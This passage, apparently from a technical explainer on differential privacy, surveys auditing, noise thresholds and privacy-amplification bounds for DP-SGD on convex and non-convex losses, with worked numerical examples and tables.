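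They also collected observations faster. At each step the auditor forms one batch with the canary's gradient and one without, and measures how strongly each noisy sum points in the canary's direction. Each step therefore provides a pair of observations, so two training runs are enough where thousands were needed before. The auditor then uses composition to convert the leakage of single steps into an ε for the whole run. The audit therefore does not test composition itself, but composition is exact when the adversary sees every step and the canary is the worst case each time.

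On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with a model that reached 79% accuracy at ε = 8, the measured lower bounds were 0.95, 3.73 and 7.09 for theoretical values of 1, 4 and 8. Shopping records and random pixels gave similar results. So ordinary data offers little protection against this adversary, and the gap in 2021 came mostly from the measurement. The highest figures rely on a Bayesian estimate of the error rates, and Nasr and colleagues admit it's unclear whether such estimates are sound lower bounds. With standard confidence intervals, the bounds were 0.75, 3.40 and 5.80, still well above the 0.41, 1.37 and 3.63 from the direct conversion.

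The adversary in these audits sees every intermediate model and inserts a gradient. Audits that used crafted images instead also came close to the theoretical ε for one network architecture when ε was below 10, but not for another architecture. When the adversary saw only the final model, the highest lower bound on ε was about 1.6, compared with a theoretical value of 8. This gap could reflect real protection or a weak attack.

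Tight audits can also find bugs, since a lower bound above the claimed ε proves that the guarantee is false. Nasr and colleagues deliberately added several bugs to DP-SGD while claiming ε = 1.27. When the code clipped the batch average instead of each gradient, their audit measured an ε above 35, while older methods measured less than 10, which suggested that some privacy remained. When the code added slightly too little noise, their audit caught the error once the true ε reached 1.57, but the older methods still missed it at 2.17.

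*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reduces the computation further, with a method that needs a single training run. It compares the scores of many canaries, some included and some left out, fits a bell curve to each group, and reports the smallest ε consistent with the data. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) summarize the field in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, writing that audits of DP-SGD come within about 30% of the upper bound under a broad range of assumptions, including some in which the adversary sees only the final model.

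So the accounting of DP-SGD with Poisson sampling is essentially tight for an adversary who sees every step and can choose the gradients. This doesn't rule out accurate private models or a better algorithm than DP-SGD.

### Does a tight bound make private models inaccurate?

The noise threshold for shuffled training that Ertan and van Dijk published in January 2026 comes closest to saying so. Accountants fix the noise and ask how private the run is. Ertan and van Dijk instead ask how little noise is possible if privacy is to mean anything. For one pass over shuffled data in M updates, they prove that either

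σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or the trade-off function stays a fixed distance away from random guessing. If we plot miss rates against false positive rates, guessing gives the straight line on which the two sum to 1. The largest distance κ between the trade-off function and this line is then at least

κ ≥ (1/√8) × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

For M = 1,000, ln M is 6.91, so the noise threshold is 1/√13.8 = 0.27, and κ is at least 0.32. The largest possible distance is 0.71.

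The proof uses a simple attack. As in the 100-step example, the adversary subtracts everyone else's gradients from each noisy update. After rescaling, this leaves 1,000 noise draws with standard deviation 1. If Jane's record is in the data, one of these numbers is higher by 1/σ. The adversary doesn't know which one, so it guesses "member" if the largest number exceeds 1/σ. When σ is at the threshold, 1/σ is 3.72. A single noise draw exceeds 3.72 about once in 10,000 times, so the largest of 1,000 does so about 10% of the time. If Jane is present, her own number exceeds 3.72 half the time, and sometimes another number does, so the adversary misses her about 45% of the time. The two error rates sum to about 0.55. The square root of 2 ln M appears because the largest of M noise draws is roughly that high, and Jane's signal has to stand out above it.

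We can convert this into a bound on ε by adding the two inequalities that the definition imposes on an attacker's errors. Ignoring δ, the false positive and miss rates must sum to at least 2/(1 + e^ε), so a sum of 0.55 requires ε to be at least about 0.96. For Poisson sampling, the guaranteed distance κ is about 37% smaller, because a record has about a 37% chance of never entering a batch during the pass.

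The simple formula guarantees only that ε is at least 0.96, a value many developers would be glad to have. The true value at the threshold is far higher. Ertan and van Dijk ran a numerical accountant on a news dataset that takes 937 updates per pass, with σ at its threshold of 0.27, and found that ε was at least 22.1 after one pass. Their other examples ranged from 19.5 to 28.8.

This result is less restrictive than it sounds, because in all of these examples a developer who wants a single-digit ε already has to use more noise than the theorem requires. Exceeding the threshold is also not enough to make a run private. The shuffled run with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 steps had a threshold of 0.23, and its ε was still about 11.

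Ertan and van Dijk also trained models with noise exactly at the threshold, to show that even this much lowers accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, accuracy after 25 passes fell from 82.2% to 43.4%. With batches of 512 it fell from 79.5% to 61.9%, and a text classifier lost about 9 points. The theorem does not make these losses unavoidable. The CIFAR-10 run with 43.4% accuracy had an ε of at least 219, while Nasr and colleagues reached 79% on the same images with ε = 8. The difference probably comes from the training setup, because Ertan and van Dijk kept most settings at the values that worked best without noise, and noise does the most harm when batches are small. They say that they did not aim for peak accuracy and that their result does not make private learning infeasible.

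Private models are less accurate than non-private ones in current practice. Modi and colleagues cite best accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 60% at ε near 1 and just over 80% at ε near 8 for private models trained without other data, while non-private models exceed 99%. These figures show what people have achieved with DP-SGD so far. They don't establish a lower bound on the error of every private algorithm, and neither do the audits or the threshold.

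### A tight proof for an algorithm that others can beat

The results of a DP-SGD audit apply only to DP-SGD. A different algorithm can add noise more cleverly and produce a better model with the same privacy guarantee against the same adversary, who sees every step.

Changing how training samples records can slightly reduce the noise required for a given privacy guarantee. Under Poisson sampling, the number of times training uses each record is random. If the expected number is 10, about one record in 300 enters 20 or more batches, and such cases matter a great deal when δ is tiny. Random allocation avoids them by using every record the same number of times, at randomly chosen steps. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) proves that random allocation is the best choice in the limits of very low and very high noise, among all schemes that place each record independently and use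 it equally often on average. Across more than 60 realistic configurations, it reduced the required noise by up to 9.6%, with gains at low noise and no difference from Poisson sampling at high noise. Dong and Özgür had to write a more exact accountant to measure the gain, because existing ones overestimated ε for random allocation. Better proofs can therefore still lower ε for newer samplers, even though little is left to gain for Poisson sampling.

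Larger gains may come from changing the noise. DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step, and this noise accumulates in the model. An alternative called DP-FTRL correlates the noise across steps so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise. In *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023), the best scheme for estimating an average takes a fresh draw at each step and subtracts about half of the previous draw, an eighth of the one before, a sixteenth of the one before that, and so on. An adversary who sees every step could exploit these correlations, so the draws have to be larger to keep the same guarantee, but the cancellation removes more noise than the larger draws add.

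With learning rate η, the final error due to privacy noise is proportional to η if the noise is independent and to η² ln²(1/η) with the best correlated noise. At η = 0.01 these are 0.01 and about 0.002, so this error falls roughly fivefold, ignoring constant factors. For linear regression without clipping, the improvement can be as large as a factor of d/ln d with d parameters. It is largest when the data varies mainly in a few directions. In the other directions, the gradients are too weak to correct old noise, so it helps for the algorithm to cancel it.

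The comparison somewhat favours correlated noise. The analysis uses each example once, in batches of one, and leaves out the privacy amplification that DP-SGD gets from keeping its batches secret, which is one of its main advantages. Still, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report earlier experiments on images and text in which correlated noise was never worse than DP-SGD and often much better. But Modi and colleagues write that after a decade of research no algorithm has "dethroned" DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, though they count DP-FTRL among its competitive alternatives. That is a judgement about the default choice in practice, and it leaves open how much accuracy a better algorithm could recover.

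## How much privacy does a convex loss buy when only the final model is released?

In the 100-step example, ε is 4.4 against an adversary who sees every step. Releasing only the final model doesn't necessarily lower it, even when the loss is convex. A linear loss is convex and perfectly smooth, and its gradients are constant. The final model is then the starting point plus the sum of the 100 noisy steps, and an adversary can learn as much from that sum as from the individual steps. So ε can still be 4.4, and more steps still raise it.

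Getting a smaller ε requires later noise to hide the effect of Jane's record faster than further training on the record renews it. This can happen when training uses her record only once, when a strongly convex loss makes old effects fade, or when the parameters must stay in a bounded set.

### How later noise hides an early difference

*Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) studied a run that uses each of n records once, one per step, in an order that may be public. The proof uses a property of gradient steps that is easy to check for a loss f with a single parameter.

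Take two models at u and v, with u > v. Since f is convex, its slope never decreases from left to right, so f′(u) − f′(v) is at least 0. Since f is smooth, this difference is at most β(u − v). After one gradient step the gap between the models is

(u − v) − η(f′(u) − f′(v)),

which lies between (1 − ηβ)(u − v) and u − v. If η is at most 2/β, then 1 − ηβ is at least −1. The models may swap sides, but they never end up further apart than they started. The same holds with any number of parameters.

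Suppose that Jane's record is used at step t, and compare this run with one that uses another record in its place. No gradient is longer than L, so step t moves the two models at most 2ηL apart. After that, both runs use the same records. Noise is added at step t and at every later step, for a total of j = n + 1 − t draws. With noise multiplier σ and clipping threshold L, each draw moves a model by a random amount with standard deviation ησL.

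We can give both runs the same noise, but shift each draw in Jane's run by at most 2ηL/j towards the other model. The gradient steps in between never widen the gap, so the j shifts close it and both runs end at exactly the same model. The other run's final model is then what Jane's run would have produced with shifted noise, so telling the two final models apart is no easier than telling shifted noise from ordinary noise.

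That is hard, because each nudge shifts a bell curve by only 2/(σj) standard deviations. Under composition the squares of the shifts add up, so the whole run is at least as private as a single draw from one of two bell curves whose centres are

μ = √j × 2/(σj) = 2/(σ√j)

standard deviations apart. One big shift would cost 2/σ. Dividing it among j draws is cheaper because the cost depends on the squares.

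With σ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the record used in the last step has μ = 1 and ε = 4.4. A record with ten draws still to come has ε = 1.2, and one with 100 has ε = 0.34. Feldman and colleagues state the result as a Rényi divergence of 2α/(σ²j) and track the gap with a hybrid of divergence and distance. The version with nudges is closer to *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (Bok, Su and Altschuler, 2024), which proves such results directly for trade-off functions.

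Unlike amplification by sampling, this argument does not need secret batches, and it works even when the noise in a single step gives almost no privacy. But the last record gets no amplification, and a guarantee for the whole dataset has to cover that record too, so the result alone doesn't lower the ε of a run. Feldman and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to stop at a random step, so that no record is sure to come last. With enough noise, every record's Rényi divergence is then of order (ln n)/n. The other is to run the last steps on public data, so that many noise draws follow every private record. With k public records, the error due to noise falls by a factor of √k, but this gain requires public data, which plain DP-SGD does not use.

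### Strongly convex losses

Most training uses each record many times. In full-batch training, Jane's record pushes the model by up to 2ηL/n at every step, so little noise has covered the most recent pushes. A strongly convex loss makes the older pushes fade, because each gradient step multiplies the gap between two models by at most a factor c < 1. For a small enough learning rate, c is 1 − ηm, where m is the strong convexity constant.

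For a loss shaped like a bowl we can compute the privacy exactly. After T steps Jane's pushes add up to (2ηL/n)(1 + c + c² + … + c^(T−1)), which levels off instead of growing forever. The variance of the accumulated noise is (ησL/n)²(1 + c² + c⁴ + … + c^(2T−2)), which also levels off. The final model follows a bell curve, so dividing the total push by the standard deviation of the noise gives

μ = (2/σ) × √[(1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T) × (1 + c)/(1 − c)].

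Bok and colleagues proved that no other smooth, strongly convex loss gives weaker privacy, provided that η is at most 2/(β + m). Composition would give μ = (2/σ)√T. So a run of any length that releases only its final model is at least as private as a run that releases every model and lasts (1 + c)/(1 − c) steps, or about 2/(ηm).

*Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (Chourasia, Ye and Shokri, 2021) gave the first bound of this kind. It treats full-batch training as a continuous-time diffusion and shows that the Rényi divergence grows in proportion to 1 − e^(−ηmT/2), so it approaches a ceiling exponentially fast. It also gives an example of a loss function whose divergence is within a factor of four of the bound. For short runs the bound is about twice the one from composition. It becomes the smaller of the two only after roughly 3.2/(ηm) steps,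 or 160 steps in one of the paper's illustrations, where η = 0.02 and m = 1. The exact formula of Bok and colleagues halves the ceiling and removes the disadvantage for short runs.

Full-batch steps take a lot of computation on large datasets. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) extends the result to small batches, including batches made by shuffling the dataset once and splitting it. With batches of b records, its bound beats composition after about 1/(ηm) + n/b passes over the data. In the paper's plots, this takes 75 passes with 50 records in batches of two. With 60,000 records in batches of 600, the second term alone is 100 passes. The paper's baseline applies the formula for Poisson sampling to shuffled data, which can greatly understate ε, so the bound may beat a correct baseline sooner.

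### Convex losses on a bounded set

Training on a loss that is convex but not strongly convex may never bring two models closer together, so something else has to limit how far apart Jane's record can push them. In *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Altschuler and Talwar (2022) keep the parameters in a convex set of diameter D (a length here, not a dataset). Whenever a step takes the model outside the set, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point inside, which never increases the distance between two models.

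Their proof cuts the run R steps before its end. Whatever happened before the cut, the two models are at most D apart. The last R steps then have to hide this gap, and nudges of length D/R do so at a Rényi cost proportional to

αD²n²/(η²σ²L²R).

They also have to cover the pushes that Jane's record makes after the cut, which composition bounds by a cost proportional to αR/σ². (Both costs are for full batches.) A larger R lowers the first cost and raises the second, and the two balance at R = Dn/(ηL). Earlier steps cost nothing more, so the privacy loss stops growing after about Dn/(ηL) steps. For random batches with sampling probability q, the Rényi divergence is at most of order

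(αq²/σ²) × min(T, Dn/(ηL)),

as long as each batch holds less than a fifth of the data and the noise is not too small.

Jane's record moves the model by about ηL/n per step on average, so the threshold, Dn/(ηL), is the number of steps it needs to push the model from one side of the set to the other. After that it can't push any further. Altschuler and Talwar also show that the privacy loss in the worst case does plateau at the level of their bound, up to a constant factor. In their example, all the other records have zero loss and Jane's loss is linear. Without her record, the model moves at random inside an interval. With it, the model also drifts towards one end, and an adversary can use that drift to detect her record.

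Bok and colleagues give the constants for full batches. With gradients bounded by L, releasing only the final model is about as private as publishing every model from a run of 2Dn/(ηL) steps, so their bound helps only in longer runs.

### Comparing the plateau with composition

The table gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a two-class logistic regression on n = 10,000 records. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so gradients have length at most L = 1 and the smoothness constant is at most 1/4. Training uses full batches, a learning rate of η = 1 and σ = 20. Neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record, so each published step contributes 2/σ = 0.1 to the comparison, as in the 100-step example. For the strongly convex case, we add a penalty of 0.01 times the squared length of the parameters, which gives m = 0.02 and c = 0.98. For the bounded case, we instead keep the parameters in a ball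 of radius 1, so D = 2.

| Steps | All models published | Final model only, strongly convex | Final model only, convex on the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 17.9 | 4.4 | 17.9 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 4.4 | 92 |
| 100,000 | 634 | 4.4 | 284 |

The strongly convex plateau is useful in this example. After 100 steps, about 13% of the initial distance to the best model remains, so a developer might well want 300 steps, which leave 0.2%. Composition gives an ε of 8.4 for 300 steps, while releasing only the final model keeps it below 4.4. For a fixed ε, the developer could use 43% less noise. The reduction is limited because training on a strongly convex loss converges on about the same timescale as the privacy loss levels off. Ye and Shokri also conclude that the composition bound is only slightly looser when training converges quickly.

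It also depends on a fairly strong penalty. With m = 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the plateau is at an ε of about 159, as high as for 20,000 published steps. A strong penalty lowers the plateau but pulls the parameters towards zero, which can reduce accuracy. Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, make a related complaint that existing bounds typically need a fairly large m or small β, or else contain hidden constants that might make them meaningless for real datasets.

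On the ball, the plateau takes over from composition too late to help, after 40,000 steps, when ε is already 284. Lowering the plateau to 4.4 would require raising σ from 20 to 400. Each step would then add noise with standard deviation 0.04 to every parameter, and over 10,000 steps on a flat loss this noise would accumulate to a standard deviation of 4, twice the diameter of the ball. Changing n, D or η does not remove the problem, because a plateau at μ = 1 always requires enough noise to reach a standard deviation of twice the set's diameter in Dn/(2ηL) steps on a flat loss. The model would be mostly noise unless the data pulled the parameters back strongly, and a loss that does this is close to strongly convex anyway. Altschuler and Talwar's lower bound excludes this regime by requiring a set large enough that noise doesn't overwhelm the learning.

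Bok and colleagues test their bound on regularised logistic regression on MNIST, with δ = 10⁻⁵. After 50 passes, composition gives an ε of 30.5, earlier Rényi bounds that assume hidden intermediate models give 5.8, and the new bound gives 4.3. After 200 passes, the values are 83.8, 9.9 and 7.6, and test accuracy rises from 90.1% to 91.4%. The new bound therefore allows longer training with a smaller increase in ε, though the extra passes add little accuracy here. The batches follow a fixed cycle, and Poisson sampling would lower the composition figures, so the test doesn't show how much the method gains over ordinary DP-SGD.

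### Assuming a property of the loss or enforcing it

DP-SGD enforces its sensitivity bound by clipping gradients. The plateau theorems instead assume convexity, smoothness and a suitable learning rate, and differential privacy requires these assumptions to hold for every possible dataset, not just the developer's. If they fail for some dataset, the claimed ε may be false, and the developer may see no sign of it during training.

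Smoothness is the easiest condition to break. In logistic regression, the smoothness constant is a quarter of the squared length of the longest feature vector. Suppose a developer expects lengths of at most 1, but one record has length 100, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. That record's smoothness constant is 2,500, so it can contribute as much as 25 to the average over a batch of 100 records. If two nearby models differ along its feature vector and both give it a probability near 50%, a step with η = 1 leaves them about 24 times as far apart as before. Without further safeguards, the amplification argument fails at that step.

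For logistic regression, the developer can enforce the assumptions. Ye and Shokri add a quadratic penalty to make the loss strongly convex, shorten long feature vectors to make it smooth, and clip gradients to bound the sensitivity. The resulting smoothness constant limits the learning rate. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, draw the noise only once, before training. They also bound the features and note that the logistic loss meets their other conditions. For the convex bound, the developer also has to choose the set of allowed models. A small set may exclude the best model, while a large one raises the plateau in privacy loss. Altschuler and Talwar consider this a mild requirement because accuracy guarantees for convex losses also depend on the set's diameter or a similar distance.

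The theorems also cover fewer training methods than composition does. Altschuler and Talwar's argument does not extend to learning rates that adapt to earlier gradients, because an early gradient can then influence later steps through the learning rate as well as through the model. It also does not cover releasing the average of all the models, which is common in convex optimisation. When batches follow a fixed cycle, this average is provably less private than the last model. If the learning rate decays like t^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, the Rényi divergence keeps growing after the threshold, but only like T^a.

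Convexity is the hardest assumption to relax. Altschuler and Talwar point to simple non-convex losses for which the privacy loss keeps growing. However, Watkins and Arora report that Chien and Li have since proved that the privacy loss levels off on a bounded set, assuming only a continuity condition on the gradient.

### Why clipping can spoil the argument

Clipping the gradients of a convex loss does not necessarily combine the two approaches. The clipped gradients may not be the gradients of any convex loss, and then the distance between two models can grow.

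A record with loss w₁²/2 + 5w₂² has gradient (w₁, 10w₂). Two models at (4, 0.3) and (6, 0.8) are 2.06 apart and have gradients (4, 3) and (6, 8). An unclipped step with learning rate η = 0.1 moves them to (3.6, 0) and (5.4, 0), so the gap shrinks to 1.80. Clipping to length 1 turns the gradients into (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The same step then moves the models to (3.92, 0.24) and (5.94, 0.72), and the gap grows to 2.08. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, since the clipped gradients push these two models apart at any step size. Before clipping, the model farther from the minimum had the larger gradient, so it moved back further. Clipping keeps each gradient's direction but makes their lengths equal.

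This cannot happen with a single parameter, because a slope that never decreases still never decreases after it is capped. The same reasoning applies to generalized linear models, where the loss depends on the parameters only through one weighted sum of the record's features, as in linear regression and two-class logistic regression. The gradient for a record then always lies along its feature vector, and clipping only caps the slope in that direction. The result is the gradient of another convex loss, which is linear where the original was steepest. Altschuler and Talwar note that their theorem applies directly in this case.

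Ye and Shokri clip only the part of the gradient that comes from the data, then add the penalty's part. If they clipped the sum, the penalty's pull towards zero would stop growing with distance, and the loss would no longer be strongly convex.

Ye and Shokri state that this recipe also works with more than two classes, which looks doubtful. With three classes, the direction of the gradient depends on how the model splits probability between the two wrong classes. If a record belongs to the first class and the model gives the classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a clipped step enlarges some small changes to the model, as in the stretched bowl. A strong enough penalty might compensate, but their bound assumes that clipping leaves the penalty at full strength. Developers can avoid the problem by shortening the feature vectors until no gradient exceeds the clipping threshold.

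### If a checkpoint leaks

The small ε holds only if the intermediate models stay secret. Training software routinely saves these models, known as checkpoints, so that a run can resume after a crash. Feldman and colleagues note that the secrecy requirement rules out ordinary federated learning, which shares intermediate models.

When training makes a single pass over the data, leaking an intermediate model removes the protection that later noise would have given. If the model leaks when only ten noise draws have covered Jane's record, her ε is 1.2, even if 90 more draws follow. Releasing the final model as well doesn't raise her ε, because the later steps don't use her record.

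When every step uses her record, the leaked model and the final model each reveal information about it. The bounds hold for any starting point, so we can treat the leaked checkpoint as the end of one run and the known start of another, and combine the two by composition. In the strongly convex example, suppose a run of 1,000 steps leaks its model at step 500. Each half has reached the plateau of μ = 0.995, so together they give μ = √2 × 0.995 = 1.41, which raises ε from 4.4 to 6.5. If an adversary obtains a checkpoint every 100 steps, ε is 14.9, close to the 17.9 for publishing every model.

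*Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach where partial disclosure is part of the design. In one of its algorithms, a model travels at random among users, each of whom trains it for a while. The paper bounds what a user learns from one visit and then composes that bound over the likely number of visits.

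One leaked checkpoint therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't destroy it, and the developer can calculate the new ε. Leaks are most dangerous for developers who relied on the plateau to justify a long run. In the example, 10,000 steps have an ε of 4.4 if the intermediate models stay secret and 92 if they all leak. A developer who had budgeted for composition would keep the same guarantee even then.

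## Does hiding the intermediate models help neural networks?

The proofs for convex losses do not carry over to neural networks, because a gradient step on a neural network can move two models further apart. Hiding the intermediate models might still help. Audits by Nasr and colleagues found far less leakage from the final model alone than composition allows, and some researchers suspected that a better theorem would explain part of this gap. Work published in 2024 shows that no such theorem can hold for every loss.

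### A loss that stores the evidence in its digits

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a non-convex loss whose final model reveals as much as all the intermediate models together. The model has a single parameter, the learning rate and clipping threshold are both 1, and batches come from Poisson sampling. As in the 100-step example, an adversary who sees every step is left with one number v per step, which is the noise, plus 1 if Jane's record is in the batch. The best possible test adds up the evidence

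L(v) = ln(1 − q + q e^((2v − 1)/(2σ²)))

over all steps and says "member" if the total is high enough.

With a linear loss, the final parameter shows only the sum of the draws, and some of the evidence is lost. At q = 0.1 and σ = 1, the draws 2.5 and 0 give total evidence of 0.45, while two draws of 1.25 give 0.21, although both pairs sum to 2.5. So with secret random batches, hiding the intermediate models does help for a linear loss. (In the 100-step example it did not, because without sampling the evidence depends only on the sum.)

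Annamalai's loss removes this protection by storing the running total of the evidence in the parameter. With one parameter, a designer can choose almost any gradient formula and integrate it to get the loss. The first step only adds a random draw to the parameter, which starts at zero. Each later step works as follows.

1. Split the parameter into the nearest multiple of 10 and a remainder. The remainder is the latest draw v, and the multiple of 10 is the running total in coded form.
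2. Compute L(v), round it up to two decimals and multiply it by 1,000, so that 0.50 becomes 500.
3. Move the parameter by this coded number minus v. This adds the new evidence to the total and clears the last digits.
4. Add the next draw, which lands in the cleared digits.

Suppose the draws are 2.5, −0.4 and 0.7. The parameter is 2.5 after the first step, 500 − 0.4 = 499.6 after the second, and 440 + 0.7 = 440.7 after the third. An adversary who sees only 440.7 decodes 440 as evidence of 0.44 and adds 0.02 for the last draw, which gives 0.46. The exact total is 0.455.

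Clipping would shrink a move of 500 if it came from one record, so each record in the batch contributes an equal, tiny share. This requires an enormous dataset, and Annamalai used 10 billion records with the value 0. The neighbouring dataset had one more record, with the value 1. At q = 0.1 a batch holds a billion records, give or take about 30,000, so a move of 500 is accurate to roughly 0.015.

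Annamalai checked the construction with an audit of 10,000 runs, half on each dataset. The theoretical ε was 1, 2, 4 or 10, and the runs used either q = 0.1 for 100 steps or q = 0.01 for 1,024 steps. The ε measured from the final model matched the accountant's value in every case, though it was sometimes slightly higher because the measurements are estimates without confidence intervals, not strict lower bounds.

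The match also held in a setting where a linear loss would protect Jane well. With σ = 0.5, q = 0.01 and 1,024 steps, training uses her record about 10 times, and a linear loss would hide those 10 unit pushes in accumulated noise with a standard deviation of 16. With Annamalai's loss, the errors of the best test on the final model still closely followed the curve for an adversary who sees everything.

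However artificial this loss is, a theorem that lowered ε for all losses would have to cover it too.

### Planning the gradients before training

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) tested real networks. Its adversary inserts gradients directly, like the strongest attackers of Nasr and colleagues, but must choose them all before training starts and sees only the final model. It also knows the initial model, the other records and the batches. The adversary picks one parameter and, at each insertion, gives the canary a gradient of maximum length along that parameter. After training, it checks how far the parameter has moved.

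The audits covered three networks. Two classified CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128: a small convolutional network with 62,006 parameters and a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million. The third had only 68 parameters and was trained on housing data in batches of 400. Each audit used 5,000 trained models. On the image networks, Cebere and colleagues inserted the canary at every step of a 250-step run, every fifth step of a 1,250-step run, and every 25th step of a 6,250-step run. Each run had 250 insertions, so composition gives the same ε for all three.

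When the canary was inserted at every step, the measured ε matched the value given by composition for both image networks, even when the adversary chose its parameter at random. This is because ordinary gradients barely interfere with the canary in such large models. By a rough estimate in the paper, 128 clipped gradients spread over 62,006 parameters contribute about 0.002 of the clipping threshold to each parameter, while the canary contributes the whole threshold to one. That parameter then behaves as it would under a linear loss. Its final value is the starting value plus the noise and 250 equal contributions from the canary, so it contains all the evidence about whether the canary was used.

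In the 68-parameter network, ordinary gradients can easily mask the canary. The adversary fell short of the theoretical ε when it chose a parameter at random, but came close when it simulated the training in advance and chose the parameter that changed least.

So hiding the intermediate models does not improve the guarantee for a record that every step uses, as in full-batch training. But most networks train on small batches. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, each image appears in about one batch in 391.

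The measured ε fell below the value given by composition when the canary appeared at every fifth step, and fell further when it appeared at every 25th. It was still far above the ε measured with an older attack, which involved planting a mislabelled image and checking the final model's loss on it. The noise from the extra steps explains the decline. If the other records' gradients do not react to the canary, its 250 contributions add up to the same total as before, but there are five or 25 times as many noise draws, so the signal relative to the noise drops to 45% or 20% of its original value.

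Composition cannot take credit for this decline, because the other gradients might react, as they would on the two-valley curve.

### A landscape that keeps the difference alive

Cebere and colleagues also let the adversary design the loss, to find out how much the later gradients could reveal. The model again has one parameter, and the canary appears only in the first step. The loss has a ridge halfway between the parameter's expected positions with and without the canary. Later gradients always have the maximum size, and their direction depends only on which side of the ridge the parameter is on, so they push the parameter values in the two cases further apart.

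The audits covered up to 25 steps, with batches of 1 to 16 records and noise multipliers including 1 and 8. When the batch was large relative to the noise, the measured ε was the same after 25 steps as after the first, so the 24 later noise draws gave the canary no protection.

With small batches and large noise, the parameter sometimes crossed the ridge by chance, and the measured ε fell. But ε soon levelled off above zero, once the two cases were too far apart to mix. On a smooth convex loss, by contrast, the ε of a record used only once keeps falling towards zero as training continues. Any amplification for general non-convex losses must therefore be weaker than for smooth convex ones.

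The drop in ε at small batch sizes does not prove that privacy improves, because a better-designed landscape might preserve more of the difference. Cebere and colleagues checked numerically that their ridge was in the best place, but only for runs of two steps.

They also point out that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes large batches, so it does not rule out amplification for small ones, which they consider practically important. However, DP-SGD usually works best with large batches, and even their own CIFAR-10 runs used 128 records per batch with σ = 4. If all 128 gradients pointed in the same direction, their combined push would be 32 times the standard deviation of the noise. Hiding the intermediate models would then give no extra protection on the worst-case loss landscape, although real gradients rarely align so completely.

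### What smoothness and a bounded set can prove

Several papers prove that ε stops growing even without convexity. Most keep the parameters in a set of diameter D, as Altschuler and Talwar did for convex losses. This alone limits the privacy loss for any loss function, because two models in the set are at most D apart, so the noise added at the last step only has to hide a difference of about D. This limit is easy to prove but usually far too high to be useful.

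Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, improve on it by cutting the run shortly before its end and spreading the gap over the remaining noise draws, as in the convex proof. If the loss is smooth with constant β, one gradient step can widen the gap by at most a factor of c = 1 + ηβ. Later nudges must then close a gap that has had time to grow, so they achieve less. However long the run, all the noise after the cut is worth at most

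1/c² + 1/c⁴ + 1/c⁶ + … = 1/(c² − 1)

ordinary draws. For full-batch training, the Rényi divergence therefore levels off at about

α D² (c² − 1)/(2s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise that one step adds to each parameter.

The logistic regression from the convex case has s = 0.002 and c = 1.25, so all the later noise is equivalent to 1.8 draws. The table compares the plateaus for this example under different assumptions at δ = 10⁻⁵. The last row uses the quadratic penalty instead of the bounded set.

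| What the proof assumes | Plateau in ε | Steps before composition exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded set, last noise draw only | 504,000 | 100 million |
| Bounded set, smooth loss | 284,000 | 56 million |
| Bounded set, smooth convex loss | 284 | 40,000 |
| Smooth, strongly convex loss | 4.4 | 99 |

Without convexity, composition gives the smaller ε for any run that a developer would consider. More noise or a smaller set would not fix this, because the model would be almost entirely noise by the time the smooth plateau fell to an ε of 4.4. The set's diameter could then be only 1.3 times s, or about seven times s with a learning rate small enough that ηβ = 0.01.

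Chien and Li acknowledge that their bound improves on composition only after a burn-in period. Their main illustration has only five records and a set of diameter 1, which makes the burn-in short. In what they call a proof of concept, they also apply the bound to a small network trained on the Iris flower data, but they estimate the bound's constants by sampling nearby models, which could miss the worst case.

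Their theorem also covers losses that are not smooth, as long as the gradient is Hölder continuous. This means that for some H and some λ between 0 and 1,

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ H ‖u − v‖^λ for all u and v in the set.

Smoothness is the case λ = 1. A smaller λ allows a gradient such as |w|^(1/3), which is infinitely steep at zero, but still rules out jumps. As λ approaches 0, the condition requires only that the gradients differ by a bounded amount, which clipping already guarantees, so the bound gives nothing beyond composition and the single last draw.

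Asoodeh and Diaz had already proved a plateau for non-convex losses in 2023 by tracking δ directly and showing that noisy steps on a bounded set shrink it. According to Chien and Li, the result depends heavily on random sampling, and for full batches it is no better than the last draw of noise alone. It also requires a numerical minimisation, so a developer would have to compute case by case whether it beats composition. The result assumes either a bounded set or a strong enough pull of the parameters towards zero, and Cebere and colleagues describe these conditions as unrealistic for large networks.

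Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, give a closed formula for smooth losses with random batches of b records. The Rényi divergence is at most of order

(αC²/(nbσ²)) × min(T, (1 + ηβ)² nbD²/(η²C²)),

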